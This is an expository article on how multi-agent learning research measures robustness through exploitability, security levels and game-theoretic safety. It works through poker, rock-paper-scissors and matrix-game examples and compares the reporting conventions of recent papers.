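# Exploitability, safety and security levels as measures of robustness in multi-agent learning

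## Games, best responses and the value of a game

Multi-agent learning is the branch of machine learning in which programs, called agents, learn to act while other decision-makers act too, as in board games, poker, auctions or traffic. An agent's robustness is how well it performs against opponents who want it to fail, including opponents it never met in training. Researchers use three main measures of robustness. *Exploitability* is what a best-responding opponent gains against an agent's strategy. The *security level* is the most a player can guarantee itself whatever the others do. *Safety* is the requirement that a strategy or a learning algorithm not fall below such a guarantee. All three rest on a small part of game theory, whose central theorem John von Neumann published in 1928.

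Researchers study the worst case because a long record of wins can hide a serious weakness. In 2022 KataGo was the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze KataGo and trained a second program solely to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could easily beat the attacker. It had learned to lure KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones, a danger KataGo did not detect.

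Repairs have proved difficult. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three: extra training on positions from the attack, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. New attackers beat all three. One attacker, trained with less than 5% of the effort used to train the defender, won 81% of games against the program that had gone through the nine rounds when that program searched 512 positions per move.

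Win rates also depend on the pool of opponents. Ananda Kumar (2026), in *Alpha-Kitten*, trained agents for the card game Exploding Kittens. One training recipe produced the agents that were hardest for outside opponents to beat (a random player, a rule-based bot and two language models), but those agents came 17.7th out of 20 on average in a playoff against the other trained agents. Among the top 20 agents of a larger tournament, 15% of all trios formed a cycle in which the first agent beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first, so the three can't be ranked consistently. A worst-case measure avoids the choice of pool because it tests each agent against the opponent that is worst for that agent.

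### Strategies and best responses

Rock-paper-scissors is enough to introduce most of the terms. Two players choose at the same time. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, or both get 0 if they draw. The table gives the first player's payoff.

| First player ↓ / second player → | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

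A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation a player can face. In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, a strategy is called a policy. Rock-paper-scissors has only one situation, so a strategy is three probabilities. A pure strategy, such as always playing Rock, puts all the probability on one action in each situation, while a mixed strategy spreads it over several actions. A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each player.

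The expected payoff of a profile is the average a player would earn over many plays. It is the sum of the table's entries, each multiplied by the probability that the two players land on it. Suppose the first player chooses Rock half the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each. Against an opponent who always plays Paper, this player loses half the rounds, draws a quarter and wins a quarter, for an expected payoff of −1/4. The expected payoff is 0 against an opponent who always plays Rock and +1/4 against one who always plays Scissors.

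Paper is therefore the best response to the Rock-leaning player, meaning the strategy that earns its player the most against fixed strategies of the others. A best response never needs to be mixed, because the payoff of a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs of its actions and cannot exceed the largest of them. A best response can still do badly against other opponents. "Always Paper" earns 1/4 per round here but would lose every round to someone playing Scissors, much like the Go attacker that amateurs could beat.

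Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss. In a general-sum game the payoffs need not sum to zero, so both players can gain or both can lose.

A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which every player is playing a best response. Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium in pure actions, because at least one player could always do better by switching. If both players choose each action with probability 1/3, a player who switches still earns 0 on average, so neither can improve. This is the game's only equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can randomize over their actions.

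Many games have several equilibria. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a general-sum game in which two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other football. If they meet at the opera, the one who prefers it gets a payoff of 2 and the other gets 1. These payoffs are reversed if they meet at the football, and both get 0 if they miss each other. Both meetings are equilibria, and there is a third in which each person randomises, they miss each other with probability 5/9, and each has an expected payoff of only 2/3. We therefore learn very little about how well two agents did in this game from knowing that they reached an equilibrium.

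### The minimax theorem

A cautious player can choose the strategy with the highest worst-case payoff. Anna Karlin and Yuval Peres give an example in their textbook *Game Theory, Alive*. A hider puts either one gold coin in his left hand or two in his right. A chooser picks a hand and keeps whatever is in it. If neither may randomise, the chooser can't guarantee herself any coins, because the hand she picks may be empty, and the hider can at best limit his loss to one coin. The gap between 0 and 1 leaves it unclear what the game is worth.

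Randomising closes the gap between what the chooser can guarantee and what the hider can hold her to. If she picks the left hand with probability 2/3, she gains 2/3 of a coin on average whether the hider has used his left hand (2/3 × 1) or his right (1/3 × 2). If the hider uses his left hand with probability 2/3, he loses 2/3 of a coin on average whichever hand she picks. She can therefore secure at least 2/3 and he can hold her to 2/3, so the value of the game to her is 2/3 of a coin.

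Von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this to every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Write u(x, y) for the first player's expected payoff when the first player uses strategy x and the second uses y. Then there is a number V, the game value, such that

max over x of [ min over y of u(x, y) ] = V = min over y of [ max over x of u(x, y) ]

The left side is the highest payoff that the first player can guarantee itself, and the right side is the lowest payoff to which the second player can limit the first. The left side can never exceed the right. Without randomising, it can be smaller, as in the coin game, and the worth of the game then depends on who has to disclose a strategy first. With mixed strategies the two sides are equal, so a player can announce its probabilities in advance (though not the action it will draw from them) without losing anything.

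The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0 by symmetry. The value to the second player is always minus the value to the first, and because the game is the same for both players, the two values must also be equal, so both are 0.

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the first player at least the value V against any opponent. At equilibrium the first player earns V, and the second player's best response already makes that payoff as low as possible, so no other opponent strategy can reduce it. The payoff is still V if the two players take their strategies from different equilibria.

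The argument does not hold outside two-player zero-sum games. In the evening-out game, the person who goes to the opera expecting a payoff of 2 gets nothing if the other goes to the football. The equilibrium strategy does not guarantee that payoff, because the other person was not trying to minimise it.

Even where the guarantee holds, it only sets a minimum average payoff. The uniform strategy in rock-paper-scissors earns 0 on average against every opponent, including one who always plays Rock. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, point out that equilibrium players do not win rock-paper-scissors tournaments. The winner of a 2005 championship in Toronto, which had 495 entrants, attributed his success to reading his opponents' minds. An agent can be perfect by a worst-case measure and still earn much less than it could against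 a particular opponent.

### Repeated games and hidden cards

In a repeated game the players meet in the same one-round game, the stage game, again and again. A strategy then has to say what to do after every possible history of play, so even rock-paper-scissors acquires an enormous number of strategies. The incentives change as well. Shoham and colleagues illustrate this with a general-sum stage game in which the first player chooses Up or Down and the second chooses Left or Right (the first player's payoff comes first):

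| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down gives the first player a higher payoff than Up in either column, so the first player has no reason to play Up in a single round. But an opponent who sees Down round after round will settle on Left, and the first player will get 2. If the first player keeps choosing Up, the opponent's best reply is Right, and the first player gets 3. In a repeated game, the opponent also learns what to expect from the first player's actions. This makes it harder to judge how well a learning algorithm has done, since the opponent might have played differently had the algorithm acted differently.

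Other games unfold over several moves, with some facts hidden from some players. Game theorists write them in extensive form, as a tree. Each branching point is a decision or a random event, such as the deal of a card, and each end point carries the payoffs. An information set contains all the situations that a player cannot tell apart when choosing an action. The player's strategy must therefore use the same probabilities in each of them.

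One-card poker, or Kuhn poker, is the usual small example. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player checks or bets one chip. If the first player bets, the second player folds or calls. If the first player checks, the second player checks or bets, and the first player answers a bet by folding or calling. If neither player folds, the higher card wins.

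A second player who holds the queen and faces a bet cannot tell whether the first player holds the jack or the king, so those two situations form one information set. Each player has six such sets (three possible cards at each of two points in the betting) with two actions at each, which gives 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies. Garrido-Merchán solves the game and finds a value of −1/18 for the first player, who therefore loses an average of about 0.056 chips per hand when both players play optimally. The baseline for judging a first player's results is this value rather than zero.

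The solution includes bluffing. Suppose the first player bets and the second player holds the queen. Let p be the probability that the first player holds the jack. Folding loses 1 chip, while calling wins 2 chips against the jack and loses 2 against the king, for an average of 2p − 2(1 − p). The two options are equally good when p = 1/4, so at equilibrium the first player bets the king three times as often as the jack. If the first player bluffed more often than this, the second player should always call with the queen, and if less often, always fold it.

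Hidden information limits the best-responding opponent too. It knows the strategy it faces, including the exact frequency of bluffs, but it cannot see the other player's cards, so it must pick one action for the whole information set.

### How agents learn to play

In self-play training, an agent improves by playing against itself or earlier versions of itself. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) recounts that this method produced superhuman programs for chess and Go. Counterfactual regret minimisation also plays a game against itself repeatedly, but at every information set it keeps a running total of how much more each action would have earned, and chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals.

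In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategy from counterfactual regret minimisation approaches a Nash equilibrium, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds. Garrido-Merchán ran the tallying rule against itself on rock-paper-scissors. The strategies kept circling from round to round as each side adapted to the other's recent play, so the final round's strategy could have been badly lopsided. The average over 20,000 rounds, however, was 0.334 Rock, 0.329 Paper and 0.337 Scissors, and the best response to it, constant Rock, earns only 0.008 per round.

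Idealised forms of self-play also converge to equilibrium, so, as Wang and colleagues note, one might have hoped that KataGo's training would make it robust. But real self-play only reaches positions that the agent's own play leads to. Tseng and colleagues think this is a likely cause of the Go weakness, because an opponent identical in strength and reasoning gives an agent little reason to explore, and neither side exploits a blind spot they share. Similarly, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that trained agents for the fighting game Street Fighter still lose rather consistently to a human who stays in a defensive posture and times some low kicks.

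### Other meanings of "safety" and "security"

The word "safety" has different meanings in game theory and constrained reinforcement learning, and the two literatures are easy to confuse. In game theory, safety is a floor on payoff. In constrained reinforcement learning, it means staying out of forbidden states or keeping some cost under a limit. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) requires a team of agents to satisfy a constraint at every state they visit, as cars must avoid collisions all the time and not just on average. Neither kind of safety implies the other, since an agent can satisfy such a constraint while losing every game it plays, and a poker program can have an excellent payoff floor with no forbidden states defined.

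Security here likewise means a guaranteed payoff, not protection from hackers. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) aims to found a field concerned with protecting networks of AI agents from secret collusion, data poisoning and coordinated attacks. "Security games" are game-theoretic models in which a defender assigns guards and an attacker responds, but their name refers to the protection of sites such as Los Angeles International Airport, which has used one.

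The guaranteed payoff also has several names. Garrido-Merchán uses "maximin or security value", *Game Theory, Alive* uses "safety value", and Kevin Leyton-Brown's lecture *Minmax and Maxmin* uses "maxmin value (or safety level)". All of these refer to the security level, which is the highest payoff a player can guarantee by its own choice of strategy.

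## Exploitability: what a best-responding opponent gains

The rock-paper-scissors player from the earlier example chooses Rock half the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response, constant Paper, wins 1/4 per round on average against this player, so the strategy's guaranteed payoff is −1/4. Optimal play guarantees the game value, which is 0. The strategy's exploitability is the difference between these two payoffs, 1/4.

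In any two-player zero-sum game, let V be the game value to the first player and u(x, y) the first player's expected payoff. Then

exploitability of x = V − min over y of u(x, y)

The minimum is taken over all the opponent's strategies y, and any y that attains it is a best response to x. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) instead measures exploitability from the opponent's side, as the best responder's payoff minus the game's value to the responder. The result is the same because the game is zero-sum.

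In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses Rock loses every round to one who always chooses Paper, so its exploitability is 1, the highest possible in the game. Uniform play has an exploitability of 0, but *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that it only ties with the player who always chooses Rock.

Subtracting the game value matters when the two seats are unequal. One-card poker is worth −1/18 of a chip per hand to the first player and +1/18 to the second. A timid player who never bets and folds to every bet loses one chip per hand, in either seat, to an opponent who always bets. This player's exploitability is −1/18 − (−1) = 17/18 in the first seat and 1/18 − (−1) = 19/18 in the second. It is higher in the second seat because optimal play would have earned more there.

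### One number for both seats

Training usually produces a strategy for each seat, and researchers want a single score for the pair. They also often do not know V, since finding the value of a game is in general as hard as finding an optimal strategy for it. Adding the exploitabilities of the two strategies solves both problems. Write V₁ and V₂ for the value of the game to each player, and u₁ and u₂ for their payoffs. For a profile (x, y), the sum is

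[V₁ − min over y′ of u₁(x, y′)] + [V₂ − min over x′ of u₂(x′, y)]

In a zero-sum game V₁ + V₂ = 0, so the values drop out. A player's lowest payoff is also minus the opponent's highest, which leaves

max over y′ of u₂(x, y′) + max over x′ of u₁(x′, y)

Two best-response calculations, one against each strategy, are therefore enough, and half their total is the average exploitability of the profile. Davis, Burch and Bowling (2014), in *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength*, define the score of a profile this way for games whose value is infeasible to compute. Timbers and colleagues derive the same result, though the last step of their printed formula lacks a minus sign. Against the timid poker player, the best responder wins one chip in each seat, and the average of 1 matches the average of 17/18 and 19/18.

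Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, interpret the average as what a worst-case opponent would win per game by playing each seat half the time. Alternating seats matters a great deal in some of the paper's games. In Dark Hex on a 3-by-3 board, two players try to connect opposite sides without seeing each other's moves, and the first player can win every game. A second player who loses every game has an exploitability of 0, because no strategy could guarantee a better result. In a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, the value to the first player is about 0.67, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

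Some games have payoffs that add up to a constant other than zero. In chess, scored as 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss, the constant is 1. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used software library for research on games, gives a formula that subtracts this constant from the sum of the two best-response payoffs before halving the result. Without the subtraction, a pair of perfect chess players would appear exploitable for half a point per game.

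Averaging hides which seat is weak. An average of 0.125 can come from two strategies that are each exploitable for 0.125, or from one exploitable for 0.25 and one that is unexploitable.

### Sum, average or maximum

NashConv is the sum, over all players, of what each could gain by switching alone to a best response. In a two-player zero-sum game it equals the sum of the two strategies' exploitabilities, because the players' current payoffs sum to zero, as do their game values. However, a player's gain need not equal the exploitability of that player's own strategy. If the Rock-leaning player meets a uniform player, the uniform player could gain 0.25 by switching to Paper, even though uniform play cannot be exploited. The Rock-leaning player could gain nothing, since every strategy earns 0 against uniform play.

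Researchers report the sum of these gains (NashConv), their average across players, or the largest gain. The table shows all three for some pairs of rock-paper-scissors strategies.

| Profile | Sum (NashConv) | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-leaning against uniform | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Rock-leaning against itself | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always Rock against always Paper | 2 | 1 | 2 |

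All three numbers are zero exactly when the profile is a Nash equilibrium, but they can differ at other profiles. When both players use the same strategy in a symmetric two-player game, the average equals that strategy's exploitability and the sum is twice as large.

The last row shows that the largest gain from switching can differ from the larger of the two exploitabilities. The Rock player could turn a loss into a win by switching to Scissors, a gain of 2, while the Paper player is already playing a best response. Yet each strategy has an exploitability of 1. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, introduces the maximum of the two exploitabilities for two-player games and then extends it to more players as the largest gain from switching. The extension gives 2 for this pair of strategies, not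 the original measure's 1.

Papers published in 2026 still use the word "exploitability" for different quantities. Ganzfried uses the maximum of the players' gains and gives the sum a separate name. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, use the average. They had a language model rewrite the code of equilibrium-finding algorithms and favoured the versions that reached the lowest exploitability. Both papers include tests on three-player versions of Kuhn poker, where the maximum can be up to three times the average for the same profile. *Reinforcement Learning* applies "exploitability" to each player separately and calls the sum the duality gap. *NashPG* (2025), which presents an equilibrium-finding algorithm, defines exploitability as the expected gain of a player picked at random, which equals the average.

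A paper's printed definition may not match its published numbers. Milec, Samothrakis and colleagues (2026) print the formula for the sum in *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)* but calculate their figures with OpenSpiel's exploitability function. If the function follows the definition in the OpenSpiel paper, those figures are half of what the printed formula would give. Timbers and colleagues define exploitability as the average, but later give 4.78 as the exploitability of an agent for Leduc poker, a small test game with six cards and two betting rounds. Their results table lists 4.78 as the agent's NashConv.

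Units vary too. Poker researchers may report exploitability in chips, big blinds or thousandths of a big blind. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) measures it over matches of 1,000 rounds, so always playing Rock has an exploitability of 1,000 rather than 1. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a report on attempts to reproduce earlier results, had to convert published poker figures to one definition before comparing them. Anyone comparing numbers from two papers needs to do the same, and an unexplained factor of two is a good reason to check the code.

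The choice of convention can also affect training. Ganzfried's algorithm repeatedly adjusts the players' strategies to lower a chosen score. In a three-player version of Kuhn poker with five cards, lowering the sum of the players' gains brought the maximum gain down to 0.0016, while lowering the maximum directly brought it down only to 0.0236. The maximum depends on whichever player currently has the most to gain, and this can abruptly become a different player from one step to the next. The sum includes every player's gain and changes more smoothly.

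### Lower exploitability means a higher guarantee

Rearranging the definition for a single strategy gives

guaranteed payoff of x = V − exploitability of x

The rules of a two-player zero-sum game fix V, so lowering a strategy's exploitability raises its guaranteed payoff by the same amount. Suppose the Rock-leaning player moves halfway towards uniform play, choosing Rock with probability 5/12 and Paper and Scissors with probability 7/24 each. Constant Paper is still the best response, but it now wins only 5/12 − 7/24 = 1/8 per round. The player's exploitability has fallen from 0.25 to 0.125, and the guaranteed payoff has risen from −0.25 to −0.125.

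A researcher can therefore rank strategies for the same seat without knowing V, because the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff is also the least exploitable. V is needed only to calculate the size of the remaining shortfall. By the minimax theorem, some strategy reduces this shortfall to zero. The identity fails outside two-player zero-sum games, because an opponent who maximises its own payoff may not minimise anyone else's.

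### A strong chess player and one who always resigns

Two agents of very different ability can have the same exploitability. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable. If a program always answers the same moves in the same way, an opponent who has found one winning line can repeat it in every game. Assuming that perfect chess ends in a draw, such a program's exploitability is either 0 or half a point. The superhuman Go program KataGo, which lost more than 97% of its games to the attacker trained against it, was almost as exploitable as a program that plays at random.

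The problem is less severe in poker, where exploitability can take a whole range of values because chance deals the cards, good strategies randomise and the players can win or lose different numbers of chips. But Davis and colleagues show that a similar difficulty remains. One poker strategy might lose the maximum whenever the opponent makes a certain choice at the start, while another might lose that much only to one complete plan of play. The two have equal exploitability, although an opponent would find the first weakness much sooner.

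For such cases Davis and colleagues propose testing a strategy against a series of increasingly skilled opponents, ending with the exact best response. Their opponents used UCT, a search method that works out a reply by playing sample games against the strategy. With no samples UCT plays at random, and as the number of samples grows it approaches a best response. In Leduc poker they trained strategies to do well against UCT opponents with a given number of samples. Against opponents with that many samples or fewer, these strategies earned more than a near-equilibrium strategy did. However, an exact best response could beat them badly, and UCT opponents with many more samples also exploited their weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues suggest a related measure, the amount of training an attacker needs before it starts to win.

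Exploitability already shows correctly whether any opponent could beat the chess program, and it gives the same result for the program that resigns. The additional tests address the complaint by also measuring how hard such an opponent is to find.

### An opponent who knows the whole strategy

The best-responding opponent knows the agent's probabilities in every situation. Davis and colleagues doubt that real opponents come close to this ideal. In a large game, even an opponent who had the full strategy would probably lack the resources to compute a best response during play, and one who had to learn the strategy from the hands it saw would be much worse off. They argue that if a strategy stays private, it is not clear that its owner needs to worry about anyone fully exploiting it.

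There is evidence that exploitability is a poor guide to results in matches. In 2009 Kevin Waugh played a pool of Leduc poker strategies against one another and ranked them in two ways. The correlation between exploitability and rank was only 0.15 when he ranked them by average winnings, and 0.30 when he ranked them by repeatedly removing the worst performer. The winning strategy in one event at a 2010 computer poker competition was more exploitable than three of the strategies it beat.

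More recent results suggest the opposite. Rudolph and colleagues compared seven learning algorithms in 7,000 training runs across five games with hidden information, each with millions of information sets. Three fairly simple algorithms, which adjust a strategy's probabilities directly towards higher payoffs, had the lowest exploitability overall. They also matched or beat the other algorithms in head-to-head play, with margins of up to 0.52 per game. Rudolph and colleagues conclude that in complex games, low exploitability tends to go with reliable winning, even when it is above zero.

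This evidence is limited because four of the five games are rather similar, and because Rudolph and colleagues used exploitability to choose which of each algorithm's trained strategies would play the matches. The three leading algorithms had similar exploitability and performed about equally against one another. Exploitability may therefore predict match results well when the differences in exploitability are large, but poorly among closely matched strategies.

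Assuming a well-informed opponent is also useful even if the agent never meets one, because a strategy's guaranteed payoff holds against every opponent, including those who know less than the best responder. Predicting average winnings instead would require knowing which opponents the agent will meet and how often, and Rudolph and colleagues note that this distribution may be impossible to identify or may not exist. Secrecy also does little to protect a released program, because anyone with a copy can train against it for as long as they like, as KataGo's attackers did.

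### Winning from weak opponents

An agent's exploitability depends only on its worst opponent, so it doesn't measure how well the agent does against others. To measure how much this can leave out, Caen and colleagues built a very aggressive Leduc poker opponent that was exploitable for 1.26 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a standard bet). A near-equilibrium strategy won only 0.018 big blinds per hand from it, while an agent that had learned to adapt to opponents won 0.839.

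Part of this gap arises because they made the opponent by altering the equilibrium strategy only where it already randomised between actions. At equilibrium, a player randomises only between actions that earn the same amount against the other player's equilibrium strategy, so using one of them too often loses nothing against that strategy. The equilibrium strategy's expected winnings from this opponent were therefore close to zero. Similarly, in one-card poker, a first player who bluffs too often with the jack loses nothing extra to a second player who calls at the equilibrium rate.

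Equilibrium play wins from opponents who make outright errors, but often much less than a best response would. Timbers and colleagues played a near-equilibrium strategy against the Leduc agent whose NashConv was 4.78. A best response would win 2.39 per game from that agent, averaged over the two seats. The near-equilibrium strategy won 0.72, about 30% as much.

Lanctot and colleagues conclude that neither average winnings nor exploitability is enough by itself. They tested agents in 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs, some deliberately weak and most from two competitions held in the early 2000s. An agent's score was its average winnings against the 43 minus its loss to its most successful opponent. Greenberg, the winner of the second competition, won an average of 288 points per match and lost at most about 4, for a score of 284.5. A program that always played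 Rock scored −1,610. Uniform play scored −9, since it won nothing on average and appeared to lose 9 points to its most successful opponent.

The true exploitability of uniform play is 0, so those 9 points are measurement error. Average results over a limited number of matches vary by chance, and picking the worst of 43 tends to pick the unluckiest. The measurement can also underestimate exploitability, because the 43 programs may not include an agent's worst opponent. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new opponents against each program, they found an average loss of 420 points, compared with 316 using opponents from the pool. The combined score also weights winnings and losses equally, which Lanctot and colleagues present as one simple choice among several.

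### Ratings from match results

Ratings give credit for beating weak opponents, and they easily separate a strong chess player from one who always resigns. They require only match results. In the Elo system, which began in chess, each player has a single number, and a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.76. Glicko-2, a later system, also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

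Elo gives each player a single number, which cannot represent a cycle of wins. If three programs play a tournament in which one always plays Rock, one always plays Paper and one always plays Scissors, each beats one of the others and loses to the third, so all three end up with the same rating. Elo then predicts an even contest between any two of them, although the result of every match is certain.

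The ranking also depends on which programs enter. If a second program that always plays Scissors is added, the Rock program wins two of its three matches and comes first, while the Paper program drops to last with one win. None of the original programs has changed, and each still has an exploitability of 1. If the extra program had always played Paper instead, the Scissors program would have come first.

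Many researchers choose between the two kinds of measure according to the game. Milec and colleagues use Glicko-2 for games without hidden information, such as Othello and Hex, and exploitability for poker and other games with hidden information. For games too large to calculate exploitability exactly, *NashPG* reports approximate exploitability and the results of 1,024 head-to-head games against each competing algorithm. Rudolph and colleagues object that head-to-head results are hard to compare across papers because the field has no agreed set of opponents.

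Newer ranking methods allow for cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but their rankings still depend on which agents are entered. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) uses two of these methods, AlphaRank and Soft Condorcet Optimization, to rank a pool of search algorithms that includes 15 established ones. An agent that came first in such a tournament could still lose badly to an opponent outside the pool.

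## Security level: the most a player can guarantee

Exploitability is a shortfall from the game value, which only two-player zero-sum games have. The security level exists in every finite game. To find it, a player works out what each of its strategies would earn if everyone else did their worst, and picks the strategy for which that amount is highest:

security level = max over x of [ min over y of u(x, y) ]

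Here u is again the player's own expected payoff, and y now covers everything the other players could do. A strategy that achieves the maximum is a maximin strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, the security level equals the game value, so the maximin strategies are exactly those with zero exploitability.

The other players' payoffs do not appear in the formula. A player can therefore calculate its security level without knowing what the others want, whereas it would need their payoffs to find an equilibrium. McMahan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *VISER*, show how costly a wrong guess about those payoffs can be. With numbers filled in, one of their examples is this game (the first player's payoff comes first):

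| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |

Up guarantees the first player a payoff of 1. But if the first player wrongly believes that the second earns its 1 from Right rather than Left, it will expect Right and choose Down, hoping for 3. The second player actually prefers Left and plays it, so the first player gets 0.

### The linear program

For a two-player game with a payoff table, a linear program finds the security level. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to constraints that are also weighted sums, and standard software solves even large ones quickly. Let aᵢⱼ be the player's payoff when it plays row i and the opponent plays column j, and let xᵢ be the probability of row i. The program is:

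maximise v

subject to x₁a₁ⱼ + x₂a₂ⱼ + … + xₙaₙⱼ ≥ v for every column j,

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = 1, and every xᵢ ≥ 0

The program maximizes v, a lower bound on the player's expected payoff whatever the opponent does. Constraints for the opponent's pure actions are enough, because no mixture of those actions can give the player a lower expected payoff than the worst single one.

The solution is often a mixed strategy. Tennenholtz (2011), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, uses a game that the game theorist Robert Aumann published in 1985:

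| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| Row 2 | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

The row player maximises v subject to 2x₁ + 6x₂ ≥ v and 4x₁ ≥ v. Row 1 alone guarantees 2, and row 2 alone guarantees 0. Moving probability from row 1 to row 2 raises the player's payoff against column 1 and lowers it against column 2. The two payoffs both equal 3 when x₁ = 3/4, so the security level is 3.

Mixing helps because the opponent has to choose a column before it knows which row the player will draw. Column 1 is worse for the player in row 1 and column 2 is worse in row 2, so neither column is worse in both. If the same column were worst for every row, the opponent could choose it, and mixing would not raise the payoff the player can guarantee.

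### Equilibrium and guarantee in Aumann's game

In the only equilibrium of Aumann's game, both players mix half and half, and each has an expected payoff of 3. Neither strategy guarantees that payoff. If the row player mixes half and half while the column player always chooses column 2, the row player gets 4 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 2. The column player also averages only 2 when mixing half and half against a row player who always chooses row 2.

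The maximin strategies do guarantee 3. The row player chooses row 1 with probability 3/4 and gets 3 on average against either column. The column player chooses column 1 with probability 1/4 and gets 3 on average against either row. Each player can therefore guarantee the same payoff that its equilibrium strategy earns only if the other player also plays the equilibrium.

The two maximin strategies do not form an equilibrium. The row player can earn 3.5, a gain of 0.5, by always choosing row 1 against the column player's maximin strategy. The column player can earn 4.5, a gain of 1.5, by always choosing column 1 against the row player's maximin strategy. NashConv, the sum of these gains, is 2.

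A researcher who ranked the two profiles by NashConv would therefore prefer the equilibrium, even though its strategies guarantee less. This could not happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where equilibrium strategies also guarantee the game value.

Game theorists have disagreed about how to play such games. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, recount that John Harsanyi called them "unprofitable" and defended maximin play as the rational choice. Aumann wrote that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies". But if both players expect the other to play maximin, each would do better by deviating. The row player who switches to row 1 to gain the extra 0.5 also lowers its guarantee from 3 to 2, however, and the gain depends on predicting the column player correctly.

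### When the guarantee matches an equilibrium payoff

Tennenholtz proves that the result in Aumann's game extends to other two-player games with two actions each, provided they meet two conditions. Neither player has an action that is never worse than the other and sometimes better, and a player's two actions always give that player different payoffs against any fixed action of the opponent. In such a game, if a player's maximin strategy is mixed, the player's security level equals their expected payoff in a Nash equilibrium.

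To see why, let the row player's payoffs be a and b in the first row and c and d in the second. In the mixed equilibrium, the column player's probabilities must make both rows earn the same, or the row player would not mix. Solving for those probabilities gives the row player an equilibrium payoff of

(ad − bc) / (a − b − c + d)

The formula for the row player's equilibrium payoff does not include the column player's own payoffs. A column player who cared only about minimizing the row player's payoff would choose the same probabilities, since any others would let the row player earn more from one of the rows. The lowest payoff such an opponent can enforce is the row player's security level, so the equilibrium payoff equals the security level. Tennenholtz proves this by solving for the maximin strategy separately and getting the same fraction. In Aumann's game, both payoffs are (0 − 24)/(2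 − 4 − 6 + 0) = 3.

The equilibrium whose payoff matches the security level may be a poor one. In the earlier game of choosing between the opera and the football, the player who prefers the opera can guarantee an expected payoff of 2/3 by going there with probability 1/3. This equals their payoff in the mixed equilibrium, which is the worst of the game's three equilibria.

The theorem fails if the maximin strategy is pure. Tennenholtz gives this example:

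| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 100, 100 | 40, 210 |
| Row 2 | 60, 200 | 50, 90 |

Column 2 is worse for the row player in both rows, so a hostile opponent would always choose it. The most the row player can guarantee is therefore 50, by playing row 2. In the game's only equilibrium, the column player, pursuing its own payoff, chooses column 1 a fifth of the time. This gives the row player an expected payoff of 52, which it cannot guarantee.

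In some larger games, a player can also guarantee their equilibrium payoff. Pruzhansky's *Maximin play in completely mixed strategic games* (2013) builds on his earlier proof that, under fairly general conditions, maximin strategies guarantee the payoff of an equilibrium in which every player uses every action with positive probability.

### Guaranteeing a share of the equilibrium payoff

Even when a player's security level is below its equilibrium payoff, the player may still be able to guarantee a good share of that payoff. In his competitive safety analysis, Tennenholtz calls a strategy C-competitive if, as the number of players grows, the lowest equilibrium payoff is at most C times the payoff the strategy guarantees.

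His main example is load balancing. Each of n players sends a message along one of two lines, and players who choose the same line share its capacity. If k players choose the same line, each gets X/k on the fast line or αX/k on the slow one, where α is between 1/2 and 1. At equilibrium, the players are split between the lines so that each gets roughly (1 + α)X/n.

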